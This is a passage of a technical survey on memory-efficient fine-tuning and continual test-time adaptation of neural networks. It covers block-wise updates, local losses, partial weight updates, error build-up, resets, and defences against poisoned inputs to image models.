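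With b frozen at 0, the best value of a is 1.9, because it compensates for the error in b as well as its own. When b is then updated, it moves only to 0.19, because a has already compensated for most of its error. Stopping after this single pass leaves a at the wrong value. Further passes reduce the error slowly, since each turn multiplies the loss by 0.81, and it takes 13 more turns to bring the loss below 0.01. Updating a and b together can reduce the loss to 0, and from the same starting point this takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.263.

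The damage depends on the term 1.8uv, which couples the two parameters. If it were 0.2uv, one pass would lower the loss from 2.2 to 0.0099. Layers in a real network can also compensate for one another, as they did in the surgical fine-tuning experiments.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, studied this coupling for a scheme with much smaller turns. Each block takes one gradient step, and the next block computes its gradient after that step. They compared this with taking the same steps simultaneously. For two parameters and a small learning rate η,

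sequential loss − simultaneous loss ≈ η² × g_a × h × g_b,

where g_a and g_b are the gradients and h is the coupling, here 1.8. At a = b = 0 both gradients are −3.8, so the result is positive and the simultaneous step does better. At a = 2 and b = 0 the gradients are 0.2 and −0.2, so the sequential step does better. The better scheme can therefore change during training.

In all three experiments, which trained a digit classifier, an image network and low-rank adapters for a language model, sequential updates had the lower training loss early on and simultaneous updates had the lower loss later. An extended version of the formula identified the better scheme in 83.4% to 98.0% of 500 iterations. It requires second derivatives measured during the training runs, so it is more useful for explaining results than for choosing a scheme in advance on a small device.

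### Language models updated block by block

The best evidence that sequential updates can match full ones comes from fine-tuning language models on the final loss. *BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) divides a model into blocks, usually its transformer layers. It takes a fixed number of Adam steps on one block, discards that block's gradients and running averages, and moves to the next. After the last block, it starts again.

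For each billion parameters, training with ordinary Adam takes about 18 gigabytes: 2 for 16-bit weights, 4 for a more precise copy, and 12 for the gradients and two running averages. BAdam needs the 16-bit weights for the whole model but everything else for only one block. For a model with M billion parameters, the total in gigabytes is

2M + 16M/D.

Updating a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 blocks, one block at a time, takes 20 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, excluding activations in both cases. In practice, training Llama 3 8B this way with gradient checkpointing used at most 23.5 gigabytes and fitted on one desktop graphics card.

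The backward pass is also shorter on average. The pass crosses all D blocks to update the first but only one to update the last, so the average is (D + 1)/2 blocks. Over one epoch, BAdam's backward passes took 1.74 hours, compared with 3.20 for low-rank adapters. However, each batch updates only one block, so giving every block as many steps as it would get in a full update takes D times as many batches.

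Fine-tuning on mathematics raised Llama 3 8B's average score over six test sets from 28.2% to 44.4% with BAdam, 44.1% with full Adam and 43.3% with low-rank adapters. Full Adam did better than BAdam on GSM8K, scoring 54.5% to BAdam's 48.1%, but BAdam was more than five points ahead on two other sets. On MT-bench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, BAdam scored 6.65 to Adam's 6.23 with Llama 3 8B, but 4.81 to Adam's 4.90 with Llama 2 7B at the same learning rate.

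Training converged about equally well whether BAdam updated the blocks from first to last, last to first or in random order. Luo and colleagues also tested plain gradient descent and found that updating one block at a time led to a much higher MT-bench score than updating the full model, although the training losses were similar. They suspect that changing one block per batch preserves more of what the model had already learned.

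*MISA* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller blocks, each a single weight matrix, and chooses them at random. Matrices with larger recent gradients are more likely to be chosen, but a penalty keeps the probabilities close enough to equal that no matrix is left out. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over eight sets of commonsense questions.

| Method | What it updates | Accuracy | Memory |
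|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every parameter together | 86.7% | 150.5 GB |
| Low-rank adapters | Added matrices only | 82.5% | 35.7 GB |
| BAdam | One layer at a time | 84.8% | 34.1 GB |
| MISA | 3% of the parameters at a time | 86.6% | 34.4 GB |

MISA came within 0.1 points of full fine-tuning with less than a quarter of the memory. The results were further apart when Liu and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch, with a perplexity of 22.11 for MISA and 21.3 for Adam (lower is better). A pre-trained model starts near a good solution, so coordinating updates across blocks may matter less.

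Using smaller blocks can reduce training memory almost to the size of the model. According to *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training* (2025), a 24-gigabyte card could in theory train a model with 12 billion parameters, though very slowly. None of these methods helps if a device cannot hold the model's weights.

### What a local loss throws away

With a local loss, the device can train a block without running the later ones. But the block learns features that suit its own small classifier, and the rest of the network may need different ones.

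For example, suppose an input has three yes-or-no features. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two is present, and all combinations of those two are equally common. The third feature agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two features, and its local classifier is linear. A linear classifier can get at most 75% of answers right from the first two features, but 80% with the third, so local training keeps the third and drops one of the others. A later block could have combined the first two to get every answer right, but it never receives both, so training cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

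Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, measured this loss of accuracy in a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. They split the network into equal modules (blocks of one or more layers) and gave each a classifier and an ordinary classification loss. They then tried a remedy called InfoPro. The table gives the test error for each number of modules. End-to-end training, which trains the whole network on the final loss, had a test error of 7.37%.

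| Local loss | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| InfoPro | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

To find the cause, they trained new networks to classify images from each layer's features, and decoders to reconstruct the images from the same features. In the end-to-end network, the features kept information about the class through every layer and gradually lost other details of the image. In the locally trained networks, both kinds of information dropped within the first few modules. A linear classifier worked better on those modules' features than on the end-to-end network's early features, but later modules could barely improve on them.

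InfoPro makes each module except the last minimise

λ₁ × reconstruction error + λ₂ × class loss.

A small decoder computes the reconstruction error, which penalizes a module for discarding image details even if its own classifier doesn't need them. The class loss can be the ordinary one or, as in the table, a contrastive loss that draws images of the same class together. With 16 modules, InfoPro roughly halved the error rate, but the rate was still over five points higher than with end-to-end training.

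InfoPro can save memory with little loss of accuracy when the network is split into only a few modules. On a ResNet-110 with batches of 1,024, using four modules lowered memory from 9.40 to 3.52 gigabytes. Error rose from 6.50% to 6.93%, and training took 13.4% longer. Gradient checkpointing used 3.91 gigabytes and took 27.5% longer, but it left the error unchanged. There is therefore little reason to prefer InfoPro when the longer training time is acceptable.

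Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, tested whether later layers could recover the lost information. A ResNet-50 trained layer-wise, with a separate loss for each small block, reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for end-to-end training. When they froze the early layers and retrained the later ones together on the final loss, accuracy rose only to 90.8%, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy was due to the features the early layers passed on. Going from an 11-layer network to a ResNet-50 raised end-to-end accuracy from 91.5% to 94.7%, but layer-wise accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.9%.

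In *Go Beyond End-to-End Training*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that this limit applies to any chain of isolated modules. If I(h, y) is the information that features h contain about the correct label y, then

I(image, y) ≥ I(h₁, y) ≥ I(h₂, y) ≥ …

because each module sees only the output of the one before. In the three-feature example, the input contains 1 bit of information about the answer, and the features that survive the first block contain about 0.28 bits.

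InfoPro slows this decline but can't reverse it. Yu and colleagues instead give each module a second input, a compressed copy of the original image. With a ResNet-32 split into 16 modules, this lowered the error from 16.21% to 10.32%, compared with 12.75% for InfoPro. A shortcut from the previous module's input lowered the error only to 15.30%. The small encoders that compress the image add some memory use and computation.

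### One pass or several with local losses

InfoPro's main results come from updating every module on each batch, one module at a time. This saves memory because the device can discard one module's activations before it starts the next. The alternative is to finish training one module, store its outputs and use them to train the next. On a ResNet-110 split into four modules, training the modules this way raised InfoPro's error from 7.30% to 8.39%.

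In *Module-wise Training of Neural Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme*, Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2023) tried an intermediate schedule that divides the same total amount of training into several laps through all the modules in order. With a ResNet-101 split into two modules on CIFAR-100, laps raised accuracy from 73.31% to 74.34%, averaged over two runs. The next table gives results for a smaller network in which each of ten blocks had its own loss.

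| Training images | Single pass | Five laps | All blocks on every batch | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 68.7% | 69.5% | 72.6% | 75.9% |
| 25,000 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| 12,500 | 51.6% | 51.3% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

Repeated passes raised accuracy by about one point or less on the larger training sets. With only 5,000 images, they lowered it from 36.4% to 33.7%, while the single pass matched end-to-end training. Training blocks separately may therefore lose little accuracy when data are scarce, as they often are on a device, though all the methods did poorly with so few images.

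Laps must help here for a different reason than in the two-parameter example, where each new update of *a* corrected it for the latest value of *b*. With local losses, an early module receives no signal from the later ones, so further laps cannot adjust it to suit them. Wang and colleagues suggest that changing inputs from earlier modules act as useful noise and make later modules less likely to overfit. Laps would restore some of that noise.

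Karkar and colleagues also limit how much each module can discard. A residual block turns its input x into x + r(x). They add a penalty proportional to ‖r(x)‖², which favours small changes to x. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, a ResNet-110 split into 16 modules reached 77.2% accuracy with the penalty and 73.6% without it. End-to-end training reached 77.7% but used more than twice as much memory. These figures come from updating all modules on every batch, but for single passes the penalty made little difference.

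### Training within 100 megabytes

Using local losses doesn't always save memory, because the added classifiers need memory too. Saikumar and Varghese (2024) found in *NeuroFlux* that an established form of local learning used more memory than ordinary backpropagation. That method gave every layer a classifier with 256 convolutional filters, which produced very large activations at the start of the network, where feature maps are large.

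NeuroFlux uses fewer filters there and then works as follows:

1. It measures how much memory each layer needs at several batch sizes.
2. It groups neighbouring layers that can use similar batch sizes into blocks.
3. It loads one block into memory and trains each layer on its own local loss.
4. It writes the block's outputs to storage, where they become the training data for the next block.

Later blocks have smaller feature maps, so they can use larger batches within the same memory limit. Storing the outputs of finished blocks means the device never has to run those blocks again, but the outputs take up 1.5 to 5.3 times as much storage as the original dataset.

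On a Jetson AGX Orin with an artificial memory limit, NeuroFlux trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks within 100 megabytes. Ordinary backpropagation failed below 250 or 300 megabytes, depending on the network. When both methods fit in memory, NeuroFlux was 2.3 to 6.1 times as fast, with comparable accuracy. The comparison did not include gradient checkpointing, which would have reduced the memory that backpropagation needed.

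After training, NeuroFlux keeps only the layers up to the most accurate classifier. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, that classifier was at the fifth layer. The finished models had 11 to 29 times fewer parameters than the full networks, so they need less memory to run. Most of the original layers therefore added nothing to accuracy, as the information-loss explanation would predict.

### From training to adaptation

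All these experiments with local losses trained networks from scratch on labelled images, so none of them tested adapting a trained model to shifted data. The experiments with BAdam and MISA did start from trained models, but they used reference answers and far more memory than a phone has.

Federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and share model updates instead of the data, is closer to the conditions on a phone. Zhu and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 with some parameters specific to each device and others shared by all devices. Alternating between the two groups of parameters gave a lower training loss early on, but updating them together gave a lower loss later. The experiment had no memory limit and did not test accuracy after the data shifted.

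A deployed model's early layers already pass on useful information, and a few small local updates might destroy less of it than training from scratch does. But most deployed models have no local classifiers, so a developer would have to train them before deployment, as TinyTTA does with its exits. Without labels, each block would learn from its own classifier's predictions. Early classifiers tend to be less accurate, so their entropy or pseudo-labels would probably be less reliable training signals than those from the model's output.

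Updating blocks in turn also leaves few updates for each block when the adaptation run is short. If 512 stored images are split into eight batches, each of four blocks gets only two updates, unless the device takes more time to reuse the images. When one block can correct most of the shift, as the first block often can for corrupted images, using all eight batches to update that block may work better.

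The gap between sequential and full updates after a shift remains unknown. A direct test would compare three ways of adapting the same trained network to the same corrupted images within the same memory limit: updating all blocks together with small batches, updating them one after another in a single pass, and doing so in repeated passes.

### Sending part of a model from a server

Sequential partial updates can also reduce communication. *Deep Partial Updating* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system in which a server collects new data, retrains the model and sends the devices a small share of its weights in each round. The other weights on the devices stay unchanged. *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (Qu, 2022) keeps prediction on the device because it is faster and more reliable there.

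The weights are the expensive part to send. One VGG network takes up 56 megabytes, while a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes about 0.4. In each round, the server works as follows:

1. It trains all the weights on all the data collected so far.
2. It gives each weight two scores. The global score is the square of its total change. The local score adds up −gradient × change over the training steps, which estimates how much that weight's movement lowered the loss.
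3. It divides each kind of score by its total over all weights and adds the two results.
4. It keeps the new values of the highest-scoring weights, resets the others to their old values and trains the chosen weights again.

Suppose three weights have global scores of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04, and local scores of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04. Their combined scores are 0.74, 0.57 and 0.69. If the server can send two weights, it sends the first and third and leaves out the second, which did most to lower the loss during training but changed very little.

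Combining the local and global scores usually worked better than using either alone. When Qu and colleagues kept 10% of a VGG network's new weights and reset the rest, the training loss was 0.99 with the combined score, 1.34 with the local score and 2.03 with the global score. The full update had a loss of 0.09, so the second round of training still has to lower the loss considerably.

The server must also send the device the positions of the changed weights. If it sends 1% of the weights, an efficient code for their positions takes about 0.08 bits per weight in the model, and their 32-bit values add 0.32 bits. The total is about 1.3% of the traffic for a full update.

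The table compares each model with one that the server fully retrained in every round. Accuracy is the average difference over all rounds, in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy difference | Data sent to each device |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | −0.17 | 0.7% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | +0.33 | 1.8% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | −0.12 | 22.3% |

Choosing the weights at random rather than by the selection rule lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 11.4 points. The total saving, which also counts the data that devices upload, was up to 88.2% for the first two networks when a single device collected all the data.

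Many rounds of partial updates could leave the model stuck in a poor solution, so the server restarts training from random weights when the amount of data has more than doubled since the last restart. It sends the device only the random seed, from which the device can generate the same random weights, and then the chosen trained values. Restarting became more important as the number of rounds grew.

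Qu and colleagues drew each round's new images at random from the original training set, so the distribution stayed the same and they did not test drifting data. The server also kept every earlier image with its label, and could relearn anything that a restart erased. If conditions changed from summer to winter, most of the stored images would still show summer, and training on all of them could delay adaptation. The change might also require updating more weights than the server can send in one round. The device would then run a mixture of old and new weights until later rounds replaced the rest, and the data might have shifted again by then.

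## Repeated updates on a changing or hostile data stream

Most of the tests described so far cover a single run of adaptation. A deployed model may update itself thousands of times, each time starting from the previous result, so a method that helps for an hour can do harm over several weeks. The stream may also contain inputs designed to push the model in a particular direction.

### Error build-up and forgetting

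*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) separates two problems that appear in long runs. One is error build-up, which starts when the model trains on its own wrong predictions as if they were correct. This makes similar mistakes more likely in the next batch. Accuracy on the current data falls, and the model can end up giving almost every image the same label, as Tent did on severe noise. Errors spread along FRuDA's chain of devices in a similar way.

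A model can forget earlier data even if every prediction it makes while adapting is correct. Suppose a channel's offset β rises by 0.5 at night to compensate for dark images, and the model then classifies every night-time image correctly. The extra 0.5 is wrong for daylight images, so accuracy on the earlier daylight data can fall while accuracy on the current data rises.

Keeping each update small doesn't prevent either problem, because small updates in the same direction add up. Updates based on a model's own predictions tend to share a direction, since the same bias recurs in each batch. After 100,000 updates of 0.0001 each, a parameter ends up 10 from its starting point if every update goes the same way, but typically only about 0.03 away if the directions are random, because most of the steps cancel.

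The bias can also compound, so a model can look stable for a long time and then fail quickly. If the bias initially adds 0.1 percentage points to the share of images labelled "frog" and grows by 1% with each batch, it adds 0.27 points after 100 batches, which is too little to notice, but 14.5 points after 500.

### Batches that contain one class

Recomputing normalisation statistics from each batch can harm a model even if its weights are not updated. Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 on dogs and 0 on cars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so normalisation maps the average dog to 0.9 and the average car to −0.9. If a camera films only dogs for a minute, the batch mean is 4 and the average dog maps to 0, halfway between the values for dogs and cars in the balanced batch, so the channel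 no longer helps to tell them apart.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured this effect on PACS with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. The adapted model recomputed its normalisation statistics and averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image. Adaptation worked well when the domains arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the images arrived one class at a time, the adapted model's accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unadapted model.

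*The Norm Must Go On* (Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, 2021) concluded that image order doesn't matter for its method, DUA, which updates the stored mean and variance one image at a time. Over 300 random orderings of CIFAR-10-C, the error after 100 images varied by only 0.09 percentage points. But random shuffles almost never produce a long run of one class, so this test doesn't cover a camera that films one scene at a time.

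### When the original conditions return

In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) built a simulated driving dataset in which daylight gradually turns to night, or clear weather to fog or rain, and then back. They extended Tent to label every pixel of an image and updated the model on each frame. By the middle of a sequence, the model handled the new conditions better than before adaptation but did worse on clear daytime images. It did not recover its original accuracy when clear daylight returned.

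In the shortest sequences, the learning rate that worked best on the new conditions also caused the largest loss on the old ones. Slower changes needed lower learning rates, but a device can't predict how fast the weather will change.

Losses were smaller and mostly reversible in two methods that change only the normalisation statistics. Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)*, mix target statistics into the source ones, giving batch k a weight of

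0.1 × e^(−0.08k).

The weight falls from 9% for the first batch to 0.2% for the fiftieth, when the source statistics still make up about 30% of the mixture. A variant also changes later layers more slowly than early ones. Klingner and colleagues adapted this variant from Cityscapes to KITTI, two sets of real street scenes, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. The score rose by about 7% on KITTI and fell by 3% on Cityscapes. Adapting back to Cityscapes largely reversed both changes. However, the device needs a signal when conditions switch so that it can restore the weight to its initial value.

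DUA gave a similar result with an object detector that moved between clear weather and fog. After adapting to fog, the detector did 5.8% worse in clear weather than it had originally, but it recovered quickly once clear images returned.

One likely reason for the difference is that clear images produce the original means and variances again, which moves the statistics back. With entropy minimisation, the gradient is close to zero once the model is confident about clear images, even if γ and β haven't returned to their old values. ActMAD, which also regained its accuracy in clear weather, compares features with stored source statistics, so its loss does move the model back. These experiments used different tasks and data, so they don't isolate the cause.

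### Averaged teachers and penalties

Wang and colleagues designed CoTTA to limit both error build-up and forgetting. It keeps a student, which learns, and a teacher, which makes the predictions:

1. The teacher predicts the classes of each batch. If the original model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of it.
2. The student trains to match those predictions. This can change all its parameters.
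3. The teacher moves towards the student: new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.
4. A small random share of the student's weights return to their original values.

The averaging protects the teacher from brief mistakes. With α = 0.99, a sudden change in the student moves the teacher by only 1% of that change in one step. But if the student keeps drifting by a distance d at every step, the teacher eventually follows at the same speed, about 99d behind. The random restoration is meant to limit this drift.

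*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA, which updates only γ and β. Like SAR, it skips images with high entropy. It also gives more weight to confident predictions and skips images whose predicted probabilities resemble the running average of those it has already used. Similar images would produce similar gradients, so skipping one saves a backward pass with little effect on adaptation.

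EATA then adds a penalty for forgetting:

penalty = sum of importance × (current value − original value)².

A parameter's importance is its Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the parameter affects predictions on data like the source. If two parameters have importances of 10 and 0.1 and have each moved by 0.1, they add 0.1 and 0.001 to the penalty, so the penalty pulls the more important one back much harder. The developer can calculate importance without labels by using the model's own predictions on a small set of source-like images. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), the developer needs to do this only once, before adaptation begins.

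### Resets on long streams

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such safeguards last. Its benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), gives each model 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual continual test on ImageNet-C. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one fades out as the other grows stronger. Each run stays at one of three difficulty levels, on which an unadapted ResNet-50 scores about 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard).

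On the medium level, Tent scored 1.4% and CoTTA 7.7%, both below the unadapted model. EATA scored 35.4%. Without its penalty, EATA fell to 1.1%, though it had been two points more accurate that way on the shorter test. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy slightly at first but can prevent a collapse later. EATA didn't help every network, and it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 42.0% to 38.5%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics on each batch, with no learning, gave 27.9% on the ResNet-50 and never collapsed.

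RDumb drops the penalty and instead returns γ and β to their original values every 1,000 updates. It scored 38.9%, the best result on the medium level. In separate tests, accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a reset loses little accuracy. Resetting at all mattered more than the exact interval. On held-out corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

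In Press and colleagues' test, CoTTA restored 0.1% of the weights at each step, so each weight also returned to its original value about once every 1,000 steps, but the weights returned at different times. A restored weight then trained on predictions that unrestored weights had already distorted, which may be why CoTTA still collapsed. The two methods also use different losses.

By 2026, RDumb was no longer the most accurate method. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reran many methods on CCC with a ResNet-50. ROID, one of the newer methods, repeatedly mixes the model's current weights with its original weights.

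| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Fixed resets helped ROID only on the hard level. When Lim and colleagues made each corruption last for a random time, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on that level too, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

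The adaptive resets are Lim and colleagues' own method, ASR. It averages the model's class scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities p and calculates a concentration,

C = sum of p log p.

With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 when the model favours no class and 0 when it puts everything in one class. ASR resets when C rises above its running average, which starts high to prevent early resets. It resets the last layers first and includes more layers the further C has risen, because damage from wrong labels tends to start near the output. A penalty like EATA's then helps recover useful knowledge that the reset erased. In one set of runs, ASR averaged 38.3% over the three levels, compared with 35.9% with resets at fixed intervals and 35.4% when each reset covered every layer.

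The 44% gain that Lim and colleagues report on the hard level is relative. The absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points, and the model still misclassifies nearly four images in five. They also chose ASR's settings on a sample of the hard level, where its lead is largest. With a vision transformer, ASR's lead over fixed resets shrank to 1.7 points on average (47.7% compared with 46.0%).

Comparisons with RDumb depend on which method is being reset. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat RDumb at every reset interval tested, but its version of RDumb reset a different method, RoTTA. In Lim and colleagues' tests, RoTTA collapsed on CCC, and PeTTA scored 22.6% on the medium level, compared with 39.4% for RDumb.

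*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval suits every case. Its own method needs no reset interval, but the paper describes that method's performance as comparable to RDumb's. Fixed resets are therefore still a useful baseline, though the published interval may not suit a small device. With batches of 64, the 200 updates that RDumb needs to recover take about 12,500 images. A camera that processes one image a second would collect them in three and a half hours, while a phone that takes 20 photographs a day would need almost two years.

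### Stored states and rules for when to adapt

A device that repeatedly meets the same conditions can store separate settings for each, as EmbodiTTA does, and start from the closest match. This avoids relearning how to handle fog, for example, every time it returns. But the device may choose the wrong settings, and each set can still accumulate errors. ReservoirTTA also keeps separate states for different conditions. Lim and colleagues added it to ROID and repeated four corruptions 20 times. Average accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.8%, whereas ASR raised it to 41.6%.

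Another way to save time is to adapt less often. EmbodiTTA adapts only when prediction entropy rises, and PACE stops searching once its solution stabilizes. Neither rule tests whether an update would improve accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' controller, PORTAL, uses a few labels to check whether adapting the model helps. For each batch, it compares the predictions of the unadapted model with those of one or more adapted versions. It requests labels only for images on which they disagree, since the others can't show which model is better. It stops requesting them when no remaining label could change the choice of model, or when the likely gain is too small to justify another label.

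On the PACS stream that arrived one class at a time, PORTAL scored 51.28%, slightly above the unadapted model and far above the version that always recomputed its statistics. A simpler selection rule was tested on VLCS, another collection of image domains. Always using the adapted predictions there lowered the score by 11.3 percentage points, while checking labels first reduced the drop to 0.4. Selection gains nothing when adaptation reliably helps, as on CIFAR-10-C, where PORTAL used about 612 labels and scored 79.26%, compared with 79.65% for always adapting. PORTAL also needs someone to provide labels, such as a user who corrects mistakes.

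The next table gives the approximate extra memory for a ResNet-50 at 32 bits per number. The network has about 25.6 million parameters, of which 53,120 are γ and β.

| Remedy | What the device stores | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | Teacher and original copies of every parameter | 205 MB |
| EATA | Original value and importance of each γ and β, and an average prediction | 0.4 MB |
| Fixed resets | Original γ and β | 0.2 MB |
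| ASR | Original γ and β, with running averages of their values and importances | 1.1 MB |
| Stored states | Normalisation settings for each condition | 0.4 MB per condition |
| PORTAL | Original statistics beside the new ones, and label counts | 0.2 MB or more |

These totals leave out saved activations, which are much larger for CoTTA because it updates the whole network. ASR and PORTAL also need extra forward passes to compare the adapted model with the original.

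### Poisoned inputs

Anyone who supplies part of the unlabelled stream can influence an adapting model. An altered image affects only its own prediction in a frozen model that normalises with stored statistics, but in an adapting model it can also change predictions on other people's images. If the images share batch statistics, the effect reaches everything else in the batch. If the device updates stored statistics or parameters, the effect continues into later batches until something reverses it.

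The risk is greatest for a model that many people share, such as one on a server or in a public camera. A phone that adapts only to its owner's photographs is less exposed, though an outsider could still put something in front of its camera.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) studies attacks in which an attacker inserts malicious images into a batch to target another user's unaltered image in the same batch. The attacker needs access only to the test data, which operators are less likely to monitor than the training data.

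*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) studies lasting damage from an attacker who can't choose where the poisoned inputs appear in the stream. In one experiment, each input had a fixed probability of being poisoned. The experiment ran over 100 inputs for some methods and 40 batches for others, including Tent. A low proportion of poisoned inputs reduced accuracy significantly.

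*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measures how much attacks harm predictions on benign users' images, with higher scores meaning more harm. On ImageNet-C, the more damaging of its two attacks scored 78.0 against Tent, 72.6 against SAR, 66.4 against CoTTA and 57.7 against ROID. These scores rank the methods but are not percentage points of lost accuracy, since the models' accuracy on ImageNet-C is far below 78% to begin with.

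Updating fewer parameters gives little protection. Tent changes less than 1% of the network and had the worst score, while CoTTA changes all of it and did better. The 2023 poisoning study also attacked DUA, which changes only means and variances. Normalisation layers affect every feature that passes through them, so changing a few parameters can do a lot of damage. For example, setting a channel's γ to 0 removes everything the channel had detected. The main security benefit of a partial update is that the device can undo it from a small stored copy.

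*MedBN* (2024) proposes replacing the mean in batch normalisation with the median as a defence. If a feature has a value of 0 in eight images and 90 in a malicious one, the mean is 10 but the median is still 0. This works only while most images in the batch are benign, and it doesn't remove a malicious image's contribution to the gradient. Entropy filters are also unreliable, because they let through any poisoned image that the model classifies confidently. An operator can also limit how much of each batch comes from one user, or keep separate adapted settings for different users.

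A common objection is that these studies give the attacker unrealistic access. In MedBN's main tests, the attacker knows the model, the adaptation method, the defence, the other images in the batch and even their labels. Someone who extracts a model from a phone might learn the model and the adaptation method, but would rarely see other users' images. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether a defence survives the worst case, but they overstate how easily an ordinary attacker would succeed. The objection applies less to the 2023 poisoning study, which found serious damage even though the attacker could not control the order of the stream.

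### Detecting harm and rolling back

Without labels, an operator has to rely on indirect signs of harm, and a model's confidence is an unreliable sign under shift. Sun and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose from 3.3% in clear daylight to 64.7% at night in simulated scenes, and from 9.6% to 48.6% in real scenes. Tent and similar methods also train the model to be confident, so a collapsing model can appear to improve.

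The size of the parameters is also a poor early warning of collapse. Press and colleagues found that it grew sharply under entropy minimisation only after accuracy had collapsed.

Concentrated predictions are a more useful sign. In one run on CCC's hard level, ASR's measure of concentration had an absolute correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. The measure can still raise a false alarm when a camera captures many images of one class. Lim and colleagues argue that unnecessary resets do little harm, and in one test, a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy. But unnecessary resets may do more harm on a device that needs hours or days to adapt again.

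A small set of labelled source images can reveal forgetting. If a model scores 80% on 200 such images, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points would be clear evidence of forgetting. These images don't measure how well the model handles current conditions. To check that, the operator can follow PORTAL and label a few recent images on which the adapted and original models disagree. If the original is right on 13 of them and the adapted model on 4, adaptation is probably doing harm.

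An operator can prepare for a rollback as follows:

1. Keep the original parameters and normalisation statistics where updates can't overwrite them.
2. Save a snapshot of the adapted settings only after the model passes its checks.
3. If a later check fails, stop adapting and restore the last snapshot. Clear the running averages and optimiser state too, because they can carry the damage forward.
4. Test the restored model, and return to the original if it also fails.

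Slow drift or poisoning may have begun before the last snapshot, so only the original model is certain to be unaffected. Adapting again on the same data could repeat the damage, so the model should stay frozen until the operator finds the cause. For a ResNet-50, 20 snapshots of the normalisation settings take about 8.5 megabytes in total, but if all the weights are updated, each snapshot takes about 100 megabytes. Scheduled resets are a useful backup because they limit how long undetected damage can last.
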